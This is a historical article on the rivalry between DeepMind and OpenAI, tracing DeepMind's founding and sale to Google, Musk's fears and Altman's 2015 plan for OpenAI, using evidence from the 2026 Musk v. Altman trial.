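# The rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI and the start of the race to build advanced AI

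## The two laboratories, the people and the question

DeepMind and OpenAI are two companies that set out, five years apart, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with the in-house group Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders feared what Google and DeepMind would do with AGI if they built it first. OpenAI later added a commercial arm, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by May 2026 was valued at $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

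Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had retrained as a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg was a machine-learning researcher who helped bring the term AGI into use. Suleyman ran much of DeepMind's applied work and later went to Microsoft. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was the company's chief executive when it bought DeepMind. OpenAI had eleven founders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, supplied much of the early money and had earlier invested in DeepMind. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, is now OpenAI's chief executive. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever was a leading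 researcher at Google before he became OpenAI's scientific head.

A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains the most capable AI systems of its time. In 2015 DeepMind had a good claim to be one, but OpenAI did not, because it had a handful of researchers and no results yet. Both laboratories gave up some independence, DeepMind to Google and OpenAI to Microsoft, to get compute, which is the processing power needed to train and run AI systems.

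Here, a race is a contest in which each developer moves faster, or takes less care, because it expects a rival to get there first. Two laboratories that both speed up for reasons of their own, such as cheaper chips or a useful new published method, are not racing, even if they appear to be. Showing that there was a race therefore requires evidence that someone acted differently because of a rival.

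### What could have started it

One possible explanation is distrust between laboratories, where one laboratory's leaders believe another's would misuse AGI or build it carelessly. On this account, Musk, Altman and the others founded OpenAI because they thought neither Page nor Hassabis should control AGI. The best evidence would be private messages from before December 2015 in which they named Google or DeepMind as the danger. The explanation would also be more convincing if the founders had nothing to sell and passed up chances to work with the existing laboratory. Complaints that surfaced only after a falling-out over money or control would be much weaker evidence.

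The second candidate is commercial competition for customers, investors and staff. If that started the race, the early entrants should be companies with a business to defend or a product in view, and the bursts of speed should follow a rival's launch or funding round. A laboratory's search for money is harder to interpret. OpenAI's lawyers argued in court in 2026 that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported. A laboratory might want billions of dollars because it hopes for profits, or because it is trying to head off a rival it distrusts and the necessary computers cost billions. Its accounts would look much the same either way, so it helps to know whether the fear of the rival came before the search for money or only appeared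 later as a reason for it. Bidding wars over researchers are ambiguous in the same way.

Another explanation, rivalry between states, holds that American (or British) developers had to hurry because another country, usually China, would otherwise lead. This is the easiest of the three explanations to test by date. If governments drove the early race, the founders should have discussed a foreign government in private before making their main decisions, or state money or orders should have influenced those decisions. If China first came up after the laboratories had committed themselves, rivalry with it cannot be why they started. It could still be why they later sped up, or a useful argument to make to politicians.

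"What started the race?" also hides several questions, and people often answer one of them with evidence about another:

- What caused OpenAI to exist? This is a question about a few people in 2015.
- What made the laboratories speed up? This covers the following years, when both had staff, budgets and results to compare.
- What sustains the race now? This is about 2026, with many more developers, very large investors and governments taking an interest.

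The rivalry need not have started for the reasons that sustain it today. A quarrel between Musk and Page might explain why a second laboratory appeared without explaining the present competition. AP describes OpenAI as moving toward what could be one of the largest initial public offerings in history, and it would hardly slow down if the two men reconciled. Likewise, the money now at stake cannot explain why people set up a nonprofit with no product in 2015. Musk's own position also shifted, from funding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google to running one of OpenAI's commercial competitors eight years later.

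Even if OpenAI was founded out of distrust, a race might have started without it. Facebook had also tried to buy DeepMind before the sale to Google, so at least one other rich company was interested.

### The lawsuit behind the record

Much of what outsiders know about the early years comes from one legal case, *Musk v. Altman*. Musk sued in California in 2024, first in state court and then in federal court. According to AP, he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business behind his back. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he was suing because he could not have sole control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman also accused Musk of trying to hobble the company to benefit his own AI business.

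Musk sought $150 billion in damages according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), or up to $134 billion according to The Decoder. He wanted the money to go to charity, Altman removed from the board, and the for-profit structure undone. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019, was also a defendant, accused of aiding the alleged breach.

The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a nine-person jury. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year time limit for suing. The jury's role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to The Decoder, the jurors answered the verdict form's questions about the time limit and never got to the allegations.

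So the verdict did not settle the disputed history. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor who discussed a possible appeal with Bloomberg Law, said the courts had not reached the substantive issues and it was unclear whether they ever would, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*. In a statement carried in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may not get far, because the date the time limit ran out is a question of fact, as Goldman noted, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

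A verdict on the merits would not have helped a historian much anyway. The legal issue was whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman later broke it. Why the founders were afraid of Google, and whether they were right to be, was a side issue. Gonzalez Rogers even kept some of it out of the courtroom. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could testify about, she told him that existential risk (the danger that AI might destroy humanity) was outside the scope of the trial.

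### How far to trust the sources

The case did make many documents public. Gonzalez Rogers ordered the lawyers to release admitted exhibits by three o'clock each day, in an order reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman Mar 16 2026* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer counted hundreds of pieces of evidence. From 4 May anyone could listen to the proceedings live, according to a trial notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Musk had finished his three days of testimony by then, so most people know it through reporters and transcripts.

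The emails and text messages are the best part of this record, because their writers did not know how things would turn out. But litigants chose which ones to release. Musk's side attached some to its court filings, and OpenAI published others on its website in March and December 2024 to rebut him. The trial added only what one party wanted in evidence and the judge admitted. This selection matters most when something seems to be missing. If no released message from a given year mentions China, perhaps nobody thought of it, or perhaps neither side's lawyers had any use for the messages that did. Neither side had an obvious reason to hide such messages, so their absence is weak evidence that nobody thought of it.

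Some of the redactions hide important details. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's AI plans. Brockman replied with what he thought OpenAI's path must be, but that part is blacked out in the copy OpenAI published. In a December 2018 email, Musk wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of somebody whose name is also blacked out. The visible words can vary slightly between copies too. A sentence in a 2017 email from Sutskever has "given the non-solicit agreement" in the court exhibit and "even the non-solicit agreement" on OpenAI's website. That difference is harmless, but it is a reason not to base an argument on a single word.

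Who a message was written for also matters. Altman sent his 2015 messages to Musk, whose money and name he wanted for the project, and he had every reason to know that Musk was worried about Google. A line about getting ahead of Google is therefore good evidence of what Altman thought would persuade Musk. It is weaker evidence of Altman's own motives, and needs support from what he did or from what he told people he was not asking for money.

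The problem with testimony is that people with a great deal to gain or lose are recalling events from years earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that on his first day in court, Musk traced the whole story of OpenAI to an insult, saying that Page had once called him a "specieist". Something like that exchange probably happened, since Musk had told the story long before the trial, but the date is less clear. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the argument in 2013, while The New York Times placed it at a birthday party in 2015. The first date is before Google bought DeepMind and the second is a few months before OpenAI's launch, so how well the story explains OpenAI's origins depends quite a lot on which is right.

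Older documents can sometimes support testimony that suits the witness. Altman told the jury that the founders did not want AGI under any one person's control. The claim was useful against Musk, but Altman did not invent it for the trial, because Brockman and Sutskever had raised the same worry with Musk in writing in September 2017. Without such a document, we have to judge the witness's character. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive document after two weeks of testimony. It quoted Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe, but they went on to decide the case on whether Musk had sued in time.

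Agreement between the two sides is also weaker evidence than it looks. Musk wanted to show that OpenAI began as a charity to protect the world from Google, and OpenAI wanted to show that it needed investors to keep up with Google, so neither had any reason to question whether Google was the main threat. Musk's companies are also suing Apple and OpenAI separately, accusing them of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026, and the case against OpenAI goes to a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters. Until then, what either side tells the press about the early years may well end up in front of that jury.

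The court record is also lopsided. Google and DeepMind were not parties to *Musk v. Altman*, so the record contains plenty about what OpenAI's founders thought of Hassabis but very little about what he thought of them. The main source for his side is *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography, which is based on long access to Hassabis. Mallaby was already interviewing him in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, so some of the book's material, like the emails, records reactions while they were fresh. For 2010 to 2015 Mallaby depends much more on memory, and Hassabis has his own reasons to remember OpenAI's founding as a betrayal. Mallaby also leans toward the view that a race was inevitable, which may be right but is also a comfortable conclusion for those who took part.

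## 2010 to 2014: DeepMind is founded and sold to Google

DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010, when few investors were interested. Fifty years of AI research had produced nothing close to a human brain, and the company had no product to sell in the meantime. Hassabis recalled in 2026 that the founders had "planned for success" even though "nothing was working" (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). He chose London partly because he thought Americans were overlooking the talent there, and he expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for four or five years. His account of that expectation may be partly hindsight, since OpenAI was founded almost exactly five years later.

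People who took AGI seriously in 2010 often feared it too. All three founders had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who wrote about the dangers of machines smarter than people. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the period, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the technology investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to use chess, which Thiel loved, to get his attention. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Mallaby's biography, reports that they received nearly half the shares in return, which would value the company at roughly $5 million. Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also worried about AI, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI,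 Anthropic, and xAI saga*.

The founders thought that understanding the risks made them the right people to build the technology. Suleyman told The New York Times that he saw no contradiction in this, because the goal was to reduce the harms, not to stop or pause the work. But this argument gives any other group worried about the risks an equally good reason to start a second laboratory, particularly if they don't trust the first.

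Hassabis hoped that only one group would ever try to build AGI. In his singleton plan, as Mallaby describes it, the best researchers would gather at a secluded centre and work on it together. His models were the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and the hidden space station in the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*. The idea came up in conversation from time to time, so it was closer to a hope than a programme. If it had worked, the researchers would not have needed to hurry, because they would have had no rivals. But it depended on the best researchers agreeing to join and everyone else trusting whoever was in charge.

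### Musk's investment

Luke Nosek, a friend of Musk's at Thiel's fund, introduced him to Hassabis in 2012 at a conference the fund organised. Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory and had lunch with Musk in the canteen. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from Isaacson's (2023) biography, Musk explained that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if there were a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation on Earth. Musk said nothing for almost a minute after Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars and destroy them there.

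He soon put $5 million into DeepMind. Isaacson says he wanted to monitor what the company was doing, and Metz and colleagues say he wanted to be closer to the technology as it developed. He normally refused to invest in companies he did not run, which makes it more believable that he wanted something other than a financial return. However, both accounts appeared eleven years later and rest largely on memory.

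Hassabis was raising money and had gone out of his way to meet Musk. Huxiu says Hassabis presented DeepMind to Musk as a new Manhattan Project, with himself as its Oppenheimer. So the fear Musk later directed at DeepMind came at least partly from the company's own fundraising. If a founder persuades an investor that his technology could end the human race, the investor is likely to care a great deal about who owns the company.

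Musk also helped bring DeepMind to Google's attention by describing it to Page a few weeks after the lunch. Mallaby's account suggests that Musk's boasting about his investment may have helped prompt the purchase. Other sources explain Page's interest differently, though the three accounts could all be true. Metz and colleagues say he saw a demonstration of DeepMind's software learning to play Atari games such as Space Invaders and Breakout, while Huxiu says that the researcher Geoffrey Hinton recommended Hassabis to him.

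### The auction for Hinton's company

Hinton was a professor at the University of Toronto. In the autumn of 2012 he and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, published a paper on a neural network, a program that learns from examples through layers of simple connected units. The network recognised everyday objects such as flowers, dogs and cars with an accuracy that surprised other scientists. Yu Kai, a researcher who had recently joined the Chinese internet company Baidu, noticed their work, and Baidu offered the three of them $12 million to come to Beijing.

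Hinton turned the offer down, but it made him realise that he had no idea what he and his students were worth. He consulted lawyers and decided to auction DNNresearch, a company with almost no assets apart from their expertise. The three had incorporated it that year, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013).

Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for Hinton's startup in December 2012. DeepMind offered $10 million, according to Huxiu, although it had raised only about $12 million in total. It soon dropped out. Auction documents used by Metz and colleagues show how the rest of the bidding went. The price rose to $20 million and then $25 million. Microsoft quit once it passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and quit again. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million. Hinton then stopped the auction while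 bids were still rising, because he and his two colleagues wanted to work for Google. *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) noted that Google did not disclose the price when it announced the purchase in March 2013.

This was commercial competition, three years before OpenAI existed. Each large bidder offered more because another company would otherwise get the researchers. The public announcements covered speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding, all useful in an internet company's ordinary products. There is no sign that Google or Microsoft bid because it feared what the other would do with AGI.

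Baidu made the first offer in the auction and was Google's last remaining rival. It was competing with other companies to hire the same three people, and Metz and colleagues give no sign that a government was behind any of the bids. Their account does show that in 2012 a Chinese company was already willing to pay about as much as Google for this kind of research. But without something more, such as state money or a government order, the auction is not evidence that a contest between the American and Chinese states had begun.

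The auction showed DeepMind that the singleton plan would be difficult to carry out on a start-up's budget. Hassabis had wanted to recruit Sutskever, and buying Hinton's company would have been a good start on gathering the best researchers in one place. He offered most of the money DeepMind had ever raised, but Google paid more than four times his offer.

### Why Hassabis sold

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to stop its technology becoming dangerous. But Metz and colleagues report that, with large companies buying up researchers, he decided he had no choice but to sell. By the end of 2012 both Google and Facebook were interested.

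DeepMind was not about to go bankrupt. In 2013 it raised another $25 million, according to Huxiu, including $13.6 million from Solina Chau, who represented the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. With the earlier $12 million, that made about $37 million, less than Google had just paid to hire three people. Thiel no longer wanted to invest more. Mallaby reports that by late 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis was also tired of having to prove DeepMind's value in every funding round.

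Google could end DeepMind's fundraising and supply its compute. Huxiu reports that Page first met Hassabis at one of Musk's birthday parties and took him for a walk. Page asked why he didn't use Google's existing resources if his goal was AGI rather than building a company. The argument suited Hassabis, who saw himself mainly as a scientist. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), reporting on Mallaby's book, describes a cash-rich parent as the one thing that OpenAI and Anthropic, a later competitor, are still trying to find.

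Google bought DeepMind mostly for its staff. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told MIT Technology Review that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. About a dozen of them worked at DeepMind, which had a staff of about 50, and he thought this was the main reason for the purchase. Robohub's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014) quoted a report by the technology site Re/code that also called the deal largely a talent acquisition and said that Page had led it himself.

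Facebook offered DeepMind's founders more money than Google did, but the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent safety board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI work. Google agreed to both conditions, but Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did not. The founders turned down the larger payout, which is better evidence of their concern about safety than anything they said about it.

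The conditions may not have been the only reason. According to Huxiu, Zuckerberg invited Hassabis to dinner and was very enthusiastic about AGI. Hassabis was suspicious, so he brought up virtual reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those, and Hassabis concluded that he was not a real believer in AGI. Safety and belief in AGI helped decide which company got DeepMind, but they don't explain why Hassabis was willing to sell at all.

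Facebook then started its own laboratory at the end of 2013. Zuckerberg recruited Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer at New York University, and let him keep his university post. Huxiu presents the laboratory as a direct response to Hassabis's refusal. If that is right, Facebook created a competitor to DeepMind two years before OpenAI was founded, and did so because it had failed to buy DeepMind, not because it distrusted anyone's plans for AGI.

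Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 but not the price. Re/code reported $400 million. On the same day, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported more than $500 million, and Metz and colleagues later gave the figure as $650 million. Some of the difference may come from confusing pounds with dollars, because £400 million was worth about $660 million at the time. The range works out at $8 million to $13 million per employee, a high price for a company best known for software that played old video games, but less than the nearly $15 million per person that Google had paid in the earlier auction.

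### Musk's attempt to stop the sale, and the quarrel with Page

Musk heard about the deal at the end of 2013 and tried to prevent it. He and Nosek tried to raise money for a rival offer. At a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype trying to talk Hassabis out of the deal. According to Isaacson, Musk argued that Larry Page should not control the future of AI. According to Huxiu, Musk also suggested that Tesla or SpaceX could buy DeepMind and provide the compute. Hassabis chose Google, which is not surprising, since Google was immensely profitable and Tesla was still years away from making an annual profit.

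Musk clearly distrusted Page by then. The best-known explanation is an argument in which Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over other forms of intelligence. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would be the next stage of evolution and a conscious machine would be just as valuable. Metz and colleagues report that Page predicted people would merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, with the best one winning. Musk gave the harshest version in court. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. None of these accounts includes Page's own recollection.

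Isaacson dates the argument to 2013 and Metz and colleagues date it to July 2015, but both set it at a birthday party for Musk in the Napa Valley in California. The New York Times reporters had spoken to two of the guests at the 2015 party. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk also put the conversation in 2015 when he testified. The later date looks more likely. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) recalls that Page was still saying in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, which would be strange if they had fallen out the year before. The confusion may come from the party where Page took Hassabis for a walk. That party must have taken place before the sale, so AI was a topic at more than one of Musk's birthdays.

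The date matters because Musk tried to block the sale of DeepMind between the two possible dates. If Page insulted Musk in the summer of 2013, the insult could have caused that attempt a few months later, and everything after it could follow from a disagreement about whether humanity deserves to survive. If the insult came in July 2015, it was about a year and a half too late to explain the phone call from the closet, and Musk would already have lost DeepMind to Page when they argued by the pool. He later called the insult "the last straw", which suggests he had earlier grievances. If the later date is right, anger at losing DeepMind must be counted among the causes of OpenAI, and it is harder to separate Musk's fear about safety from his resentment about ownership.

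Musk and Page had disagreed about AI before either date. Isaacson writes that Musk began raising the dangers of AI with Page in late-night conversations in 2012, and that Page dismissed them. Musk gave a similar account in 2023, three years before the trial, when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because he used to stay at Page's house, talk to him about AI safety late at night and come away thinking that Page did not take it seriously. By 2026 he had reduced this account to a single insult. The 2023 version fits the other evidence better, because it explains why Musk distrusted Page in 2013 whether or not the party happened that year.

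Accounts differ on whether the argument ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues say the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever from Google to OpenAI, which would make the break a result of OpenAI's founding rather than a cause.

### Whose fear was it?

DeepMind's founders don't seem to have sold the company because they feared other people building AGI, so their motives probably don't support the distrust explanation. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Hassabis wanted money, compute and an owner who shared his interest in AGI. The closest he came to fearing a rival was his worry that bigger companies would outbid him for researchers, which is commercial competition. That worry led him to give up DeepMind's independence, which he had considered a safety measure.

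Hassabis was drawn to the singleton plan before there was any particular rival for him to distrust, and no account of the sale lists keeping AGI away from someone else among his reasons for going to Google. The plan arguably already contained a fear of rivals, since its purpose was to avoid having any. The sale also brought Hassabis, Hinton and Sutskever under one owner, which was closer to the plan than anything DeepMind could have managed alone.

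Musk saw the same concentration of researchers as a danger. He told Carlson that before OpenAI the world was "unipolar", with Google's DeepMind controlling about three-quarters of all AI talent. Bengio estimated that DeepMind had about a quarter of the deep learning experts at the time of the sale. Google had others, so the real share was higher, but three-quarters was probably an exaggeration. Musk's underlying point was reasonable enough. If a single project is going to build AGI, it matters a lot who owns it, and the singleton plan didn't address what to do if people objected to the owner.

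The sale made Musk's fear worse. He had invested to keep an eye on DeepMind, and when Google bought the whole company he made a profit but lost his stake. Mallaby writes that Musk turned against Hassabis after the rejected bid and began calling him an evil genius, on the grounds that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. It is hard to judge how much of this was about safety. Musk's solution had been to own DeepMind himself, and Mallaby thinks that if Musk couldn't be the one to build AI, he wanted nobody to. But Musk had no AI laboratory of his own to promote in 2013, and he objected to Page's control before the sale went through, so the fear was probably more than an excuse for wounded pride. Hassabis invited him to join the new safety board, which met only once, in August 2015.

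## 2015: a failed safety board and the founding of OpenAI

Almost three months before the safety board met, Altman had suggested building a rival to DeepMind. On the evening of 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that many of the fifty or so best researchers would join. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, but the researchers would earn as much as people at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

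Altman was proposing to build AGI because he expected Google to build it otherwise, which is close to the definition of a race. Even if nobody could stop AI, people could still affect how soon it arrived and how carefully it was built, and Altman didn't address the risk that a second laboratory might speed up its arrival and reduce the care taken. He also gave no reason for preferring someone other than Google. Perhaps he thought Musk didn't need one, since Musk had tried to prevent Google from buying DeepMind about a year and a half earlier.

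Hassabis had used the same comparison with the Manhattan Project when he pitched DeepMind to Musk. He and Altman both wanted to gather the best researchers into one project, and they differed mainly over who should own the result. But by 2015 Google, the company Altman hoped to beat, already employed many of those researchers, so he would have to hire them away.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought a future with widely shared power was the safest. The group would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, California. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar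 and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers would get a stake in Y Combinator, so that their pay wouldn't depend on what they built. Musk replied "Agree on all" late that evening.

Altman's plan was meant to spread power widely, yet it left a lot to five people from the technology industry, including the two writing the emails. Having five people decide is still better than having one, and none of them would have owned the technology personally. But the plan did not say how anyone else could overrule them.

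Altman had also been preparing an open letter calling for AI regulation. He advised releasing it only after the laboratory was under way, and offered to leave Musk off the list of signatories. A group building AI might well have been more persuasive about regulating it. The delay also meant that the founders would join the race to build AI before asking governments to regulate it.

### The meeting at SpaceX

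The safety board that Google had promised in 2014 had still not met when Altman sent these emails. It first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, report that Page came with Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, and Eric Schmidt, its chairman. The others included Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a former PayPal colleague of Musk's, and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studied risks to humanity's survival.

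DeepMind's founders told the group they were pushing ahead with their work and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He predicted that disinformation would explode, countless jobs would disappear, and the public would blame Google. He thought the company would need to share its wealth, through a universal basic income, with people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt said the worries were completely overblown, and Page thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

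In 2014, DeepMind's founders had demanded independent oversight of their AGI work, but the three most powerful people at the meeting ran the company that the board was supposed to oversee. Metz and colleagues describe a disagreement about jobs, but no decision about who could stop DeepMind if its research became dangerous.

Musk and Hassabis came away with different complaints. Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, told Isaacson that Musk thought the board was worthless because Google's executives would do nothing to limit their own power. *Book review*, an online review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, quotes a passage that gives Hassabis's side. He had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith. In his view, they listened to DeepMind explain its plans and went on to "double-cross him" by founding OpenAI with the help of what they had learned.

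Both complaints could be fair, since Musk could have despised the board and still learned something from it. But the meeting can't be the only cause of OpenAI, because Altman sent his first email nearly three months earlier, and Musk had agreed to the June plan seven weeks before the meeting. If the quarrel with Page took place in July 2015, these dates are also evidence against it being the origin. Musk also can't truthfully say that he gave the board a chance and turned to a rival only when it failed.

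If anything, the dates make Musk's conduct look more like bad faith, because he hosted DeepMind's leaders at his own company after agreeing to help set up a competitor. Metz and colleagues don't report that he told them. Hoffman was not among Altman's five in June but was an OpenAI donor by December, so the meeting may have influenced him more than it influenced Musk.

The founders also seem to have had little need for DeepMind's secrets. In August their laboratory still had no staff or name, and they needed researchers and money, which a presentation by DeepMind could not supply. They could have learned how confident DeepMind was and how little Google's leaders worried, which might have led Altman and Musk to act more urgently on their loose agreement.

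The board never met again. Two people at its first meeting were soon funding a competitor, OpenAI, and Google could hardly have kept briefing them on DeepMind's work. OpenAI's founding may therefore have helped end the board, regardless of how much the board had encouraged OpenAI's creation.

### "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

That summer Musk also had dinner with Altman and several researchers in a private room at the Rosewood, a hotel in Menlo Park, California. Metz and colleagues place the dinner a few weeks after the birthday party and say that it led to OpenAI. The guests included Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI to found Anthropic with some of his colleagues.

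Brockman was probably describing this dinner when he testified in May 2026. The first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. Brockman added that Musk was fixated on Hassabis and brought him up "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years.

Musk was suing Brockman at the time, and a story that made Musk look obsessive was useful to the defence. The story was also nearly eleven years old, so the exact words may be wrong. But Musk's own emails support the general picture. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified...*, he wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That phrase sounds like a hostile description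 of the singleton plan, which Musk thought would leave one man or one machine in charge of everyone else.

In his May email, by contrast, Altman objects to Google and doesn't mention Hassabis. A better safety board might have reassured someone whose only worry was Google's ownership, but it would have done much less for someone who suspected that DeepMind's founder was evil.

### A billion dollars and one scientist

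On 20 November, Altman wrote that the project, provisionally named YC AI, would be a nonprofit registered in Delaware. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on its board and later elect two outsiders. The plan no longer included Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

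Musk thought the laboratory should be independent of Y Combinator. He also said that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that he had questioned the nonprofit structure from the start. He had, but his stated objection was only that giving researchers Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary would muddy their incentives. He did not mention profits for himself or a controlling stake in that exchange.

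Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that at the trial, OpenAI's lawyer implied in cross-examination that Musk's worries about safety grew stronger whenever somebody else was in control. That fits Musk's behaviour when he lost DeepMind. It fits 2015 less well, because he accepted one vote among five in June and did not ask for a majority when Altman offered him one of the first three board seats in November. He may have expected his money and fame to give him more influence than his vote did.

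Brockman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement on 22 November. He hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than a particular company winning. Musk was more concerned with the funding and wanted a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not.

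So Musk based the $1 billion figure on his rivals' budgets rather than on what the laboratory needed. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money over the next few years. Musk contributed $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to TechCentral.ie. The order of events supports the distrust explanation. Altman and Musk agreed in June to build AGI before Google did, and the comparison of budgets came five months later. At this stage, OpenAI had no product to sell and no investors to repay.

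OpenAI needed researchers, above all Sutskever. He had joined Google with Hinton after the 2012 auction, and other scientists were more likely to take a new laboratory seriously if he led its research. In a deposition in September 2025, Musk called him the most crucial recruit. PC Gamer quotes Musk as saying that Sutskever went back and forth several times between OpenAI and Google, while Page, Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep him. Altman's November plan had given Sutskever a board seat, but on the day of the launch Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes".

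### The launch

OpenAI was due to announce its launch at 1:30 p.m. on Friday 11 December. At 11:30 a.m. Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been cornering researchers at NIPS, then the name of one of the field's main annual conferences. In response, he wanted to raise everyone's pay at OpenAI by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk offered to phone anyone who seemed uncertain, and said he had told his staff that this was his top priority. At 12:15 p.m. Altman reported that Sutskever had given his word.

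The story of the counteroffers is second-hand. Altman didn't say who had told him, and he had a reason to repeat it because he was asking Musk to approve higher pay. Brockman's later emails support part of the story. In February 2016 he recalled that OpenAI had raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked its members to promise to ignore counteroffers. He also mentioned the sums Google had offered Sutskever. Google probably did bid hard for Sutskever, but it is less certain that DeepMind planned to bid for the entire team.

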